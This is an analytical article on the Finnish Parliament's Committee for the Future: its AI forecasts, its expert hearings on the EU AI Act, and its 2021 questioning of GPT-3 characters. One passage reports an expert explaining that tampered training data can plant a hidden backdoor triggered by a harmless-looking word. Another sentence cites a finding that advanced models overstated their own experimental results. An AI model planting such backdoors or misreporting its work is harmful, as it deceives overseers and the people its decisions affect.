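# Finland's Committee for the Future on artificial intelligence and algorithms

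## The Committee's role in Parliament and its technology forecasts

The Committee for the Future (in Finnish *tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of Finland's Parliament, the Eduskunta. Its 17 members, all MPs, consider long-term questions about the future of Finnish society, sustainable development, and science and technology policy. Parliament set it up in 1993, largely through the efforts of the conservative MP Martti Tiuri and the Green MP Eero Paloheimo, who had both worked at the University of Technology in Helsinki. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of its regular subjects since the 2010s.

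Most Finnish committees work through bills in one policy field and deal with the minister for that field. The Committee for the Future seldom handles bills, and its counterpart in the Government is the Prime Minister. *Agenda 2030 Reports and Future Reports in the Parliamentary Term 2015–2018* (Committee for the Future, 2019) describes its mission as a dialogue with the Government on long-term problems that cut across fields. In a review of its own work, the Committee for the Future (2011) argued that its tasks were so broad that only the Prime Minister would be a suitable counterpart, even if Finland appointed a minister for science and technology.

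The Committee also sets its own agenda, apart from the Government reports it must answer. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, warns that the Committee would lose its character as a think tank if it routinely took on legal matters. Its assigned duties include technology assessment, which means examining how technology is developing and its effects on society.

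### Opinions, reports and publications

The Committee's texts on AI come in three forms, and they differ a good deal in weight.

An opinion (*lausunto*, coded TuVL) advises another committee that is handling a matter. On EU affairs, it goes to the Grand Committee, which handles them for Parliament. The receiving committee need not follow the advice, and the Government does not have to respond. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 5/2018 vp* (2018), an opinion on the European Commission's plans for AI, contains several pages of argument and ends with one operative sentence, in which the Committee agrees with the Government and stresses the points it has made.

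A report (*mietintö*, TuVM) goes to the full Parliament, which votes on it. The Committee usually writes one to draft Parliament's reply to the Government's report on the future, which the Prime Minister's Office submits at least once in each parliamentary term. Since 2017 it has also drafted the reply to the Government's report on the UN's sustainable development goals. The other committees advise it on the sustainable development reports, and eight of them sent opinions on the first one. If Parliament adopts a resolution that the Committee proposed, the Government has to account for it in the yearly report that the Constitution requires on its response to parliamentary decisions. The Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) adds that such resolutions also bind later governments. This obligation is political, because a resolution asks the Government to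 act but no court enforces it.

A Committee publication (*julkaisu*, TuVJ) is a study or collection in the Committee's own series. Its authors are responsible for its contents, Parliament does not vote on it, and nobody has to respond to it. All the forecasts below belong to this series, so their findings gain formal standing only when members include them in an opinion or a report.

### How a hearing works

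Before it writes an opinion or a report, the Committee hears experts of its choice, either in person or in writing. For the 2018 opinion on AI, eleven people appeared in person. Nine were ministry officials, and the other two were an associate professor of consumer research and the head of an AI company. Five university researchers, a scientist from the state research centre VTT and two people from business sent written statements. A report can involve far more people. The Committee consulted 35 experts in person for its report on the sustainable development goals.

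The division matters because MPs generally value the oral hearing more. They can ask questions there, and the speaker normally hands in a text as well. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, published a study of how MPs use information, *Miten tietoa käytetään päätöksenteossa?* (2020). One of its chapter headings calls committee hearings the most important source in parliamentary work.

Committees do this work in closed meetings. The finished opinion or report names everyone who took part, and Parliament publishes written statements on its website, such as Linturi's (2021) statement on the EU's proposed AI Act, *Tekoälyn kansalais-/tukiälynäkökulman huomiointi tekoälyn sääntelyssä*. Members' questions and the experts' answers are not made public. The finished text also tends to attribute a view to "one expert" or "the experts", so readers who want to know who held it have to search the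 written statements and may not find it there. However, Eduskunta (2025) found no legal obstacle to members discussing a decision in public once the matter is closed, even if the meeting is still going on.

### How the Radical Technology Inquirer works

The Committee's first large body of evidence on AI came from forecasts it paid for. A subcommittee on radical technologies, which the MP Ville Vähämäki chaired from 2011 to 2015, wanted a systematic view of how new technology might affect society. In 2012 the Committee commissioned a method from Risto Linturi, a futurist, and Osmo Kuusi, a futures researcher who had advised the Committee since 1999. They called it the Radical Technology Inquirer. The first results appeared in Finnish in 2013 and in English in 2014, as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2014). *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi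 and Kuusi 2018) presented a second full round, as publication 1/2018 in Finnish and 10/2018 in English. The preface to the English edition calls it "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies".

*Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for the 2018 round. First, members of a social media group, which had up to 2,600 people at the time, posted links to news reports of technical breakthroughs and discussed what might come of them. Linturi and Kuusi kept about 1,600 links, suggested by 213 people. Nearly all of those people were Finnish, and only 26 were women.

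The two authors then sorted the links into 100 technology groups. Each group includes every technical solution that might remove the same bottleneck, such as "autonomous cars and trucks", so the forecast does not depend on predicting which design will succeed. They graded each group's maturity from 1 to 7. Grade 1 means that researchers have shown that the principle is possible in theory, grade 4 that a working prototype exists, grade 5 that well-funded companies are competing to finish a production model, and grade 7 that rival products are on sale and demand is rising.

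The exercise also covers 20 areas of social value, including passenger transport, health care, acquiring information and power structures. For each area, it describes how society meets the need now and a challenger that could exist alongside the present arrangement by 2037. In passenger transport, the challenger to the private car with a driver is autonomous transport as a service.

Linturi and Kuusi scored all 2,000 pairings of the 100 technology groups with the 20 areas. Each pair got 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 points for what the technology could do in that area once mature. One point means that the use would be worthwhile. Three points mean a yearly effect of €2–20, or 1–10 hours, per person in the developed world, and five points mean ten times as much. Both 10 and 20 points require an effect above €200 a year per person, or a weekly effect on the daily life of at least one person in ten.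 The technology gets 10 if it is one possible route to the challenger and 20 if the challenger requires it. Linturi and Kuusi settled the scores after 88 invited experts had criticised the areas and scores in 12 workshops. A technology group's total is the sum of its points multiplied by its maturity grade.

### The score for neural networks

Neural networks and deep learning, the technique behind most present-day AI, came first in 2018. The group scored 20 points in four areas: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. It scored 10 points in seven areas, including health care and passenger transport, 5 points in another seven, and 3 points in the remaining two. The sum is

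4 × 20 + 7 × 10 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 191,

and with a maturity grade of 5 the total is 191 × 5 = 955. The ten highest totals in Linturi and colleagues were these:

| Technology group | Sum of points | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | 159 | 4 | 636 |
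| DNA reading and writing | 90 | 7 | 630 |
| Rapid development of photovoltaics | 84 | 7 | 588 |
| Commercial platforms for the sharing economy | 97 | 6 | 582 |
| Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 |
| Real-time 3D modelling of the environment | 90 | 6 | 540 |
| Material scanner (hyperspectral camera) | 103 | 5 | 515 |

In its opinion that autumn, the Committee for the Future counted three of the ten technologies as purely AI and four more as closely linked to AI. It did not list them, but the three are presumably neural networks, AI performing local work, and speech recognition. The four would then be the self-driving vehicles and the technologies for scanning and modelling surroundings.

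Neural networks' first place is fairly safe against errors of judgement. If all four of their 20-point scores should have been 10, their total would still be 755. The places below are less secure. Self-driving vehicles would drop from second to fifth if they lost 10 points in a single area. Linturi and colleagues describe the order as only indicative.

Sources also differ on the size of the exercise. The Committee's opinion gives about 3,000 applications in the 100 groups, while the summary in the Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index's *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037* gives 2,000 application areas, the same as the number of pairs. In his 2021 statement, Linturi counted more than 300 separate applications of AI. The lists attached to each area may have been more usable for MPs. Linturi and Kuusi named 100 legislative objectives that would ease the adoption of the technologies, and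 200 future professions.

### What expert scoring can show

Scores of this kind let a legislator compare more technologies than any single expert knows. They favour technologies that affect many areas. Cloud computing reached a total of 399 without a 20-point score in any area, while curing and preventing dementia reached 132 with 20 points in health care. This is a reasonable way to spot technologies that will concern many committees at once, and it identified AI two years before language models such as GPT-3 made the subject hard to overlook.

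The scores reflect two people's judgment of what each technology might do if it matures, and are not probabilities. Linturi and colleagues defend this method by arguing that a score of 5 has to mean the same in every area, and that panels of specialists could not ensure this without an unrealistic amount of work. They also concede that one maturity grade per group is crude, since a product can be ready for maintenance crews but far from ready for entertainment. In 2022 they rejected using AI to assign the scores because it would be weak at understanding social needs, but by 2026 the Committee's forecasting project was using generative AI in most steps, according to EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*.

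Several follow-ups have checked the forecasts. The first, *Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi 2016), found some clear misses in the 2013 round, but the 25 technologies with the highest scores had on average matured faster than the rest, and the next 25 came second. This is encouraging, but Linturi was assessing his own forecasts on his own scale, only three years into a twenty-year forecast. The 2018 study also reviewed the 2013 results critically, and studies of single topics have since assessed parts of the 2018 results.

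The forecasters also had close ties to the Committee. Maria Höyssä, its senior advisor, and Vähämäki, by then a deputy member, co-wrote the 2022 account of the method, and both had helped to draft Committee opinions that cite its results. The account discloses this and states that the Committee did not influence the data collection or analysis. Linturi has also appeared before the Committee as an expert. So when an opinion cites both the forecasts and the experts in support of the same point, both may reflect Linturi's judgement alone.

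The points measure the size of an effect, not whether it is desirable, which is their most serious limit for questions of democracy and rights. Neural networks got the full 20 points under power structures because the authors thought them necessary to a future in which decisions no longer depend on where people live and power is more transparent. An authority could also use the same technology to watch its citizens more closely, and the total of 955 would be the same.

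### Algorithms and citizens in the 2018 study of tensions

The Committee saw this gap and commissioned a companion study from Toni Ahlqvist, a professor who had co-written the first forecast. *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* (Ahlqvist 2019, publication 4/2018) looks for conflicts in the material of the 2018 forecast. In its dialectical approach, a trend provokes a counter-trend, and the tension between them produces a third development that one would not have expected from either alone. Ahlqvist grouped the tensions into ten fields, including one on "algorithmisation" and algorithmic governance and another on what people expect of citizenship.

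The foreword condenses the ten fields into 24 questions that readers can ask about any technology. The questions on algorithms include whether a technology widens the range of ways to solve a problem or pushes everyone towards the most direct one, and whether it brings people closer to taking part in society or removes them from it. The foreword's example of the most direct way is the armed drone, which makes killing much easier than negotiation. The questions on citizens are whether a technology makes people more active or more passive towards public decisions, whether it works as well in sparsely populated areas, and whether its use, or the data it collects, changes people's power to decide for themselves.

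Both sides of a tension can grow together, as with voice assistants in phones and speakers. They give a person information more efficiently, but also collect information about that person in company databases. They can strengthen or weaken that person's self-determination. Describing such tensions is a better guide to a debate on rights than a column of points, because it prompts an MP to ask who gains and who loses. It doesn't show which side will prevail or how many people will be affected.

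### The 2018 forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts run to 2037, so after eight years they can be judged only on their direction. That direction was right for neural networks. More than a billion people now use AI, and it has moved well into paid work. Mazeika et al. (October 2025), in "Remote Labor Index", gave AI agents real freelance projects and found that the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them; Anthropic (November 2026), in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3% for its newest model. The 2018 study was less accurate about the form this would take. Programs that draft text and code moved into paid work before the robots did, but the study named decentralised robotics with AI and crowdsourcing as the challenger in automating work, and none of its ten leading technologies was a machine that writes.

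Self-driving vehicles have spread more slowly than their second-place ranking suggested. The American company Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026). That month, it paused freeway rides nationwide. Half a million rides a week is fewer than two for every thousand Americans. The 20 points for passenger transport assumed that the technology would save more than €200 per person a year or affect one person in ten each week, and eleven years remain to reach either threshold.

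The clearest miss so far is the forecast for blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Blockchain did not make the top ten, but the Committee interpreted the 2018 study as showing that it was rising fastest in several areas, and expected it to affect many parts of society, as AI does. In 2026, its large-scale uses are still mostly in cryptocurrencies and payments. The study's method starts from technology news, so it may well have picked up some of the excitement around Bitcoin, which had reached a record price in December 2017, a few months before the study came out.

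## What experts told the Committee in 2018 and 2021

The forecasts pointed MPs to technologies worth watching, but the Committee's views on how to govern AI came mainly from hearings. The Committee set out those views in two long opinions. The first, in October 2018, was on "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", a European Commission communication on AI policy. The second, in November 2021, covered the proposed AI Act and four other EU papers on data and digital policy.

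### The witnesses

| Witnesses | 2018, in person | 2018, in writing | 2021, in person | 2021, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry officials | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University researchers | 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| VTT (state research centre) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Companies and industry associations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The nine officials in 2018 came from eight ministries. None came from the Ministry of Justice or the Ministry of Finance, which steers the digitalisation of public services. Ethics had some representation in the written statements, through the philosopher Arto Laitinen and through Kai Kimppa, who studies the ethics of information technology.

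By 2021 most of the evidence came from computer scientists and engineers. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021) lists three speakers: Risto Linturi, co-author of the Committee's forecasts; Anita Juho, secretary general of the Technology Advisory Board; and Jussi Mäkinen, director for EU regulation at the industry association Technology Industries of Finland. Nineteen researchers and a cooperation group on information policy sent written statements.

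The Committee had already asked the nineteen to write chapters for a popular book on AI, and it then got their permission to use the chapters as expert statements. Most had not set out to assess the AI Act, though some added a separate comment on the EU proposals. The chapters were published the following February in *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"; Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022). In the foreword, the Committee describes this arrangement and says it based its views largely on the authors' material. The book's only other author is Linturi.

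Neither year's list includes a law professor, the Data Protection Ombudsman, or an organisation for civil rights, patients or disabled people. That is a serious gap in an opinion about which uses of AI the law should forbid. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee regularly hears law professors, so the gap weakens this opinion more than Parliament's work as a whole.

The computer scientist Teemu Roos, one of the 2021 witnesses, warned in *Tekoälystä ymmärrettävää* ("Making sense of AI") that Parliament should take particular care in choosing experts because so much money depends on AI regulation. Roos wanted Parliament to hear companies and their lobbyists, but also independent researchers from many disciplines, since AI is a legal and social matter as well as a technical one. The Committee repeated the warning in its opinion but left out the advice about whom to hear. Its own choice of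 experts only partly met Roos's standard. Many independent researchers gave written evidence, but none appeared in person, while an industry association had one of the three places at the hearing.

### The power of algorithms

In 2018 the Committee for the Future devoted a section of its opinion to the power of algorithms. It said that AI is impartial in the sense that it does not make the same mistakes as people, but that those who program or use it can build in assumptions, by accident or on purpose, that produce inequality.

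The experts also worried that an authority relying on AI might drift towards problems with a lot of data, because AI is most useful there. Successful prevention leaves few records compared with crimes and illnesses, so money could go to treating symptoms efficiently instead of dealing with their causes.

They also pointed out that AI can rank people by how productive they are likely to be and how much risk they pose, from the first weak signals. The Committee wrote that, at its extreme, this leads to an Orwellian world where Big Brother, or at least "some brother", watches everything people do. Algorithms were also becoming a new kind of authority, assigning drivers and specialists their next job, although an algorithm's output is no more objective or apolitical than its data.

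The section contains no case studies, so it shows how such harm could arise but not how often it does. The Committee nevertheless drew firm demands from it:

- The EU must make AI transparent and tell users which factors, values and weightings lie behind a result.
- Public authorities must not depend on opaque systems bought from elsewhere, and the EU needs its own expertise in algorithms.
- Every EU project on AI must include an ethical review and an account of how it serves people's needs.

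Transparency is the hardest demand to meet. Heikki Ailisto and Petri Myllymäki explain in the opening chapter of Ailisto and colleagues that a neural network's results come from millions or billions of tiny effects, which usually cannot be summed up in an understandable way. The Committee acknowledged that transparency would be a major challenge for developers and legislators.

The Committee also favoured trials. Important technologies were already in use before the laws on them were ready, and nobody had a clear idea of their effects, so "a culture of experimentation is the best we can do". The Committee's conditions were that ethical review run alongside each trial and that there be a system for turning the experience into understanding and legislation. Experts had suggested a library of trials for that purpose.

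### Systems that nobody controls

In 2021 an expert on AI's place in society told the Committee that the greatest danger was a society full of carelessly designed systems, running on dubious data, whose users did not understand them, rather than machines far cleverer than people. People would then live at the mercy of systems that nobody controlled. The Committee repeated this almost word for word in its conclusions and added that control might instead lie with whoever commands the algorithms.

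A security expert said that by tampering with the training data, an attacker can plant a back door in a system that handles applications, so that it always accepts or rejects those containing a certain harmless-looking word. In practice, nobody could find the back door by inspecting the finished system, so the expert recommended checking how developers had built it. Other experts similarly wanted the AI Act to require careful working methods instead of regulating technical details. They warned that without such requirements, organisations might develop AI with no documentation or quality control.

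The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly addresses this. It requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. These duties don't apply to most other systems, but a carelessly built system can do damage even if it isn't on the high-risk list.

### The difficulty of defining AI

The experts had no agreed definition of AI, and they disagreed most about where to draw the line between AI and ordinary computer systems. Roos tested the definition the Commission used in 2018, under which AI analyses its environment and acts with some autonomy to reach set goals. A radiator thermostat may well be AI by that definition, because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heat to keep the room at the chosen level.

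A company could therefore avoid a law that applies only to AI by choosing a method that falls outside the definition. An order to suspend an AI system could shut down the whole information system around it, because the two may be impossible to separate. The law would also overlap with existing laws on equality, product safety and traffic. Several experts would have preferred rules that applied to all information systems. Roos agreed that a separate regulation was a mistake, but thought it was too late to prevent one and correctly expected that the Commission would not back down.

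The Committee compared the EU's AI policy with the regulation of gene technology. An expert in one of its earlier studies had reported that applied research on genetic modification in Finland and Europe had stood still since the gene technology law took effect. The law had no mechanism for handling new techniques, so in the 2010s authorities tried to apply definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, which did not exist when legislators wrote those definitions. The Committee saw a similar risk in AI policy and urged particular caution.

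The comparison is a fair warning that definitions can become outdated, but a weaker criticism of the whole proposal, which classified AI by what people use it for and gave the Commission power to update its lists. The Committee did not oppose the Act. Its opinion ends by agreeing with the Government, which also wanted a clearer definition.

The final Act defines AI by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This excludes simple thermostats, but people could still dispute whether more advanced statistical software counts as AI.

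### Risk classes, social services and biased data

The proposal sorted uses of AI into four classes: prohibited, high risk, low risk, and minimal or no risk. Experts doubted that a developer could always know which class applied, because the risk can depend on customers the developer may not know about. For example, a company might use AI to predict when trains will pass. Passengers would use the predictions only as information, but a self-driving car might use them to check that no train is coming at a level crossing, where an error could kill someone.

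The final Act deals with part of this problem by transferring the developer's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high risk. Self-driving cars come mainly under vehicle law. A timetable company that does not know how others use its data still faces a difficulty, but it no longer has to foresee every use.

Social services authorities already sorted clients by how much they would benefit from particular services, and some experts feared that a broad reading of the prohibited uses would stop them from doing this with AI. The people who most needed help might then get less of it. In 2018, the Committee had described scoring people by risk and productivity as a step towards an Orwellian state. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern much the same technique. A score that predicts who will benefit from early support also marks that person as a likely problem,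 and the difference lies in what the authority may do with the score. The 2021 opinion makes no attempt to reconcile the two positions, beyond a general remark that restrictions should not deprive the people who most need new technology of access to it.

Under the final Act, an authority may still sort clients in this way. The Act bans scoring people on their behaviour or characteristics when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context. Systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services count as high risk. This is better than what either opinion offered, because it permits the practice and regulates the danger the Committee identified in 2018.

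The expert called Article 10(5) of the proposal one of the best parts of the Act. It let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Removing such data does not make a system fair, because other details, such as a home address, can stand in for ethnic origin. Without data on origin, a developer also cannot check whether the system treats groups differently. The expert wanted to extend the provision to every system that makes decisions about people. The final Act kept it for high-risk systems and added conditions, including deletion of the data once the developer has corrected the bias.

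### Disagreement over data and large platforms

Experts disagreed about the Commission's idea of requiring companies to share data. Supporters thought it would lead to better services and help with problems such as climate change. Others were wary of making private companies open up their data, though they agreed that data produced with public money should normally be free for anyone to use. The Committee did not take a side, but asked for researchers and schools to have secure access to open data, and for European ownership and use of European user data. The second request fits poorly with the Government's criticism of limits on the global movement of data.

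The Committee made one person's view of the large platforms look like a common one. Joni-Kristian Kämäräinen, a professor of signal processing, argued in a publication by Ailisto and colleagues that Europe should demand that the biggest technology companies be broken up. Google's search engine, for instance, would become a separate business serving all companies on the same terms. If that failed, Europe could build its own giants, as China did with Baidu and Russia with Yandex, or copy OpenAI, which Kämäräinen described as working for the common good.

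In the body of the opinion, the Committee attributes these ideas to a single statement. It also reports the opposite view, that restricting Europe's own market too much would leave the field to non-European companies, and notes that most statements took no direct position on the tech giants. The conclusions, however, attribute to "experts" the view that securing European data may require breaking up Google, founding a European platform or creating an "OpenAI-style" ecosystem. By the time of the book's foreword, the Committee was making the claim in its own name. OpenAI was also a strange model for a "decentralised, user-driven" ecosystem, since it had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and licensed its language model GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in 2020.

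### Support intelligence and imperfect trials

The Committee's main proposal in 2021 was that the EU should build its AI policy around support intelligence (*tukiäly*), meaning AI that citizens direct for their own purposes rather than AI that an authority or company applies to them. The idea came from an expert who objected that the AI Act treated citizens only as consumers of services that organisations produced with AI. The expert argued that work and everyday life increasingly depend on specialised skills, and that people without AI assistance will fall behind those who have it. Everyone should therefore, in the expert's view, have AI assistance that they control themselves.

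The opinion does not name this expert, but Linturi argues for support intelligence in the title of a written statement on the AI Act. The expert wanted a personal support intelligence in one's own language to be a civil right, provided at a fraction of the cost of public broadcasting. The Committee adopted the concept but not the civil right or the budget. Chatbots have since given many people something close to what the expert described, but companies decide how the chatbots work and what happens to the conversations. Much less has changed in who has control, which was the point of the idea.

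The Committee also wanted society to accept unfinished technology. It argued that those who wait until something new is complete and entirely safe lose their lead, and that society benefits more if it learns to tolerate mistakes. It said purely precautionary rules should not hold back technology that could help deaf people hear or blind people see. One expert had made a similar case for face recognition that helps people with memory disorders recognise those around them. These are good arguments, but the Committee made them on behalf of disabled people without hearing from any of their organisations.

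The Committee's 2021 position is compatible with its 2018 demands, but the emphasis is very different. The Committee supported trials in both years, and in 2021 it repeated that every EU project on AI needs an ethical review. But the 2021 conclusions do not repeat the demand that users learn what lies behind a result, and only refer back to the earlier opinion on the power of algorithms. In 2021 the Committee presented public procurement mainly as a way to encourage European suppliers, whereas in 2018 it had treated procurement as a reason to insist on transparency.

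The Committee also did not say whose mistakes society should tolerate, or who should bear the consequences. People can delete a faulty app they are trying out, but they have no such choice when a faulty system causes them to lose a benefit. The experts' advice on checking how developers build their systems would have helped, because an authority can accept an unfinished product while insisting on a careful and documented process. The Committee reported that advice but did not include it in its conclusions. The final Act contains a similar compromise in its regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out new systems under an authority's supervision.

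### AI in political decisions, and what later systems changed

The researchers wrote their chapters about a year before ChatGPT came out. Ailisto and Myllymäki expected all AI systems to be narrow, even those developed far in the future. A program that could beat the best players of the board game Go could not play anything else or drive a car. They did not think that adding parameters would lead directly to more general AI. The Committee likewise reported an expert's view that each AI is a separate system that learns only the task it was taught, though another expert pointed to research on a possible route to general intelligence.

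This judgement has held up worst. GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task, and the AI agents that now complete freelance projects run on general-purpose models. Such models also exposed a weakness in the AI Act that the experts had only partly seen, because the proposal classified AI by its intended use and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Legislators had to add separate rules for these models during the negotiations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them and restrict their access to the market, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). The Committee's worry about gene editing was justified on this point, although this time the new technology arrived while legislators could still change the law.

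Other predictions were more accurate. In Ailisto and colleagues, Kämäräinen named language and robotics as the next two fields for a breakthrough. He credited convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, but the progress in language came from a newer design called the transformer. Ailisto and Myllymäki also warned that larger networks would favour the companies with the most data and computing power and would consume ever more energy. Both warnings still apply. The experts disagreed about whether there was enough Finnish text to train a good language model. Those who wanted to train on global material and make the resulting model work in small languages were closer to what happened.

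Roos was the most doubtful about using language models in politics. He considered it questionable to use a model like GPT-3 to support political decisions, because it contained only the probabilities of words appearing together, so its texts had logical gaps and were often wrong. Its training data also included racist material. More generally, he saw nothing fundamentally new in AI as an aid to political decisions. It could search large collections of documents, summarise texts from citizens, or forecast economic figures and the spread of disease, using much the same tools as statistics.

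The point about logic no longer holds in general. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) described a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days. The point about reliability holds up better, because few political claims can be checked like a proof. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that two advanced models overstated the results of their own experiments.

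Roos's main argument was that balancing the economic and social interests in AI is a political question, which a few technology experts should not settle alone. This argument did not depend on how good the models were. He was also sceptical of "utopian (or dystopian)" proposals to make AI an expert adviser to politicians. His footnote to that remark cites the Committee's own press release about its questioning of GPT-3 in April 2021.

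## The Committee's experiments with AI as a witness and a research tool

On 9 April 2021, in the press release that Roos cited, the Committee for the Future (2021) reported that it had questioned OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It said it was probably the first parliamentary committee in the world to hear an AI. The chair, Joakim Strand, called the meeting one of the most interesting ever.

The hearing was part of the work on an opinion about strategic foresight (the systematic study of possible futures as a basis for policy) in the EU. The Committee had become interested in GPT-3 slightly earlier, after experts on foreign and security policy warned it that such systems would soon be able to pass for people on social media. According to the foreword in Ailisto and colleagues, the Committee then asked Risto Linturi to demonstrate how well GPT-3 could hold a conversation.

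### The set-up

GPT-3 could only continue a text, by predicting one word after another. Project December, an online service built on the model, turned this into a conversation. Linturi (2021) describes the steps in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä* ("The current state and applications of AI, with a focus on text-producing and conversational AI"). The user first describes the situation and the character. When the user types a question, the service sends GPT-3 the description, the question and an empty line for the character to speak. GPT-3 fills in the line, and the user sees only that. With the next question, the service sends the whole conversation again.

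The Committee's experts wrote descriptions of two characters. Muskie, modelled on Elon Musk, was an entrepreneur who sees "technological advances as solutions to most problems and goals". Saara, modelled on Greta Thunberg, was an expert in environmental policy who wants to back her arguments with facts. In both descriptions, the experts wrote that the character was an AI and that a committee was interviewing it about sustainable development and Agenda 2030, the UN's development goals. They also included a sample answer for each character. In these, Muskie praised urban farming under LED lamps and asked for less conservative regulation, and Saara called for binding targets to cut food waste.

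The trial had three stages. Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the Committee's senior advisor, first practised to learn how to word their questions. They then reworded some questions that MPs had sent in advance and put them to both characters. The third stage was the meeting itself, held remotely. MPs asked questions aloud and later by chat, staff typed them in English on a shared screen, and the MPs discussed the answers as they appeared. Unlike a human witness, neither character gave an opening statement.

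### Two attitudes from one model

One of the MPs' advance questions, which Linturi and Höyssä put to both characters, was what Finland could do about mental health in an "economically viable manner". Muskie's whole answer was "This problem cannot be solved." Saara's answer was that people need a safety net of unconditional basic income and guaranteed housing.

Both answers came from the same model with the same training data. The description is part of the text that GPT-3 continues, and the likely next words in an interview with an environmental expert differ from those in an interview with an entrepreneur. In Part II of the 2022 book, Linturi compares GPT-3 to a playwright. If a text begins with the claim that the moon is made of cheese, GPT-3 continues it as a fairy tale and may describe flying cows.

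The sample answers also influenced the model's answers. Linturi notes that Muskie's support for LED farming was built into the description. Saara's sample answer included the sentence "Finland can show the way", and the same words appeared three times in her answers to the MPs' advance questions. A member who did not know about the sample could easily have mistaken the experts' slogan for the model's own suggestion.

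The person asking the questions had a similar influence. In one rehearsal, Saara recommended that the forest industry export more and that Finland encourage wood pellets as fuel. After one question about biodiversity, she answered that Finland and the EU must use fewer forest products. The Committee later wrote in the book's foreword that the answers depend entirely on the values people have "programmed" into the AI. That is too strong, because Saara's answer changed after the question even though the description of her stayed the same.

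### Ten questions in the meeting

The meeting transcript contains ten questions, five for each character, mostly about poverty and unemployment. Muskie introduced himself as the head of a high-tech startup in Russia, which was not in his description, and then said that he was not really involved in high tech. His advice on poverty was to decentralise power and produce more goods locally. Saara gave a sensible but generic list of causes of poverty in Finland, including long-term unemployment, disability and single parenthood.

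Members asked the characters the same question only once during the meeting, about their weekend plans and whether these involved colours. Muskie's answer was a dance against a green-brown background, and Saara's was to go on sharing her passion for climate change. The more useful comparisons between the characters all come from the rehearsals.

When asked how technology could reduce long-term unemployment, Saara attributed the idea of a Nordic hub for talent and technology outside the largest cities to Sitra, the public innovation fund. The press release presented regional talent hubs as something GPT-3 had highlighted. Neither the release nor Linturi's statement cites any Sitra work containing the idea. The Committee could easily have checked, since Sitra's president and one of its directors were among the human experts it consulted for the same opinion.

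The rehearsals contain more obvious errors. Saara claimed that renovating buildings to save energy could create over 500,000 jobs in Finland, "nearly half of the workforce". That is less than a fifth of Finland's workforce of about 2.7 million. In his summary, Linturi reports that renovation could improve employment considerably and does not mention the mistake. He does point out one confused passage, where the answer to a question about storing solar energy for the winter was that the night sky is big enough, followed by praise for Elon Musk.

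### What Linturi concluded

Linturi warned against relying on the answers without checking them. He valued them for their range of ideas, which people could then test or put to specialists. Experts often know their own field well but miss what lies just outside it. He therefore recommended that a committee question several AI characters before hearing human experts, so that members arrive with broader questions and notice more easily when a witness has a narrow view.

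Linturi also drew a bolder conclusion, that the wording of the question affects GPT-3 much more than any bias in its training data does. He had already written this in an introduction dated 7 April, before the Committee met the characters. The trial cannot support it, because Muskie and Saara shared their training data and a bias common to both would not show up as a difference between them. The descriptions of the two characters may even have brought out biases, because GPT-3 had to draw on its training data for what entrepreneurs and environmentalists are like.

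In the book, Linturi used the trial to describe two futures for AI. In one, companies and regulators decide an AI's values, which may make it safer but raises the question of whose values they should be. In the other, which he preferred, each user chooses the character and values of their own support intelligence. He conceded that some users would want to do harm, or would not realise that what they wanted was bad for them. OpenAI had meanwhile moved towards the first future by ending public access to GPT-3 in uncensored services where users could freely choose its role.

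The freedom to choose also matters for political debate. In his statement on the proposed AI Act, Linturi compared it to choosing which journalists to read. But journalists answer for their facts and sometimes tell readers what they would rather not hear. An MP who writes the character's opinions in advance will mostly get those opinions back, which is the opposite of what Linturi wanted from AI before a hearing. His proposal works only if members also question characters they disagree with.

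Linturi also worried that the Act's proposed ban on subliminal manipulation was so vague that, read broadly, it would have outlawed the Committee's trial. The final Act bans manipulative techniques only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A meeting where MPs knowingly question invented characters falls well outside that ban.

### The opinion of May 2021

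The Committee for the Future finished its opinion on EU foresight, TuVL 3/2021, on 5 May. It reported five ways in which experts thought AI could help:

- finding early signs of change in large collections of data, such as patent databases
- sorting and grouping these observations
- condensing a very large number of possible futures into a few scenarios
- watching for events that would show a particular scenario coming true
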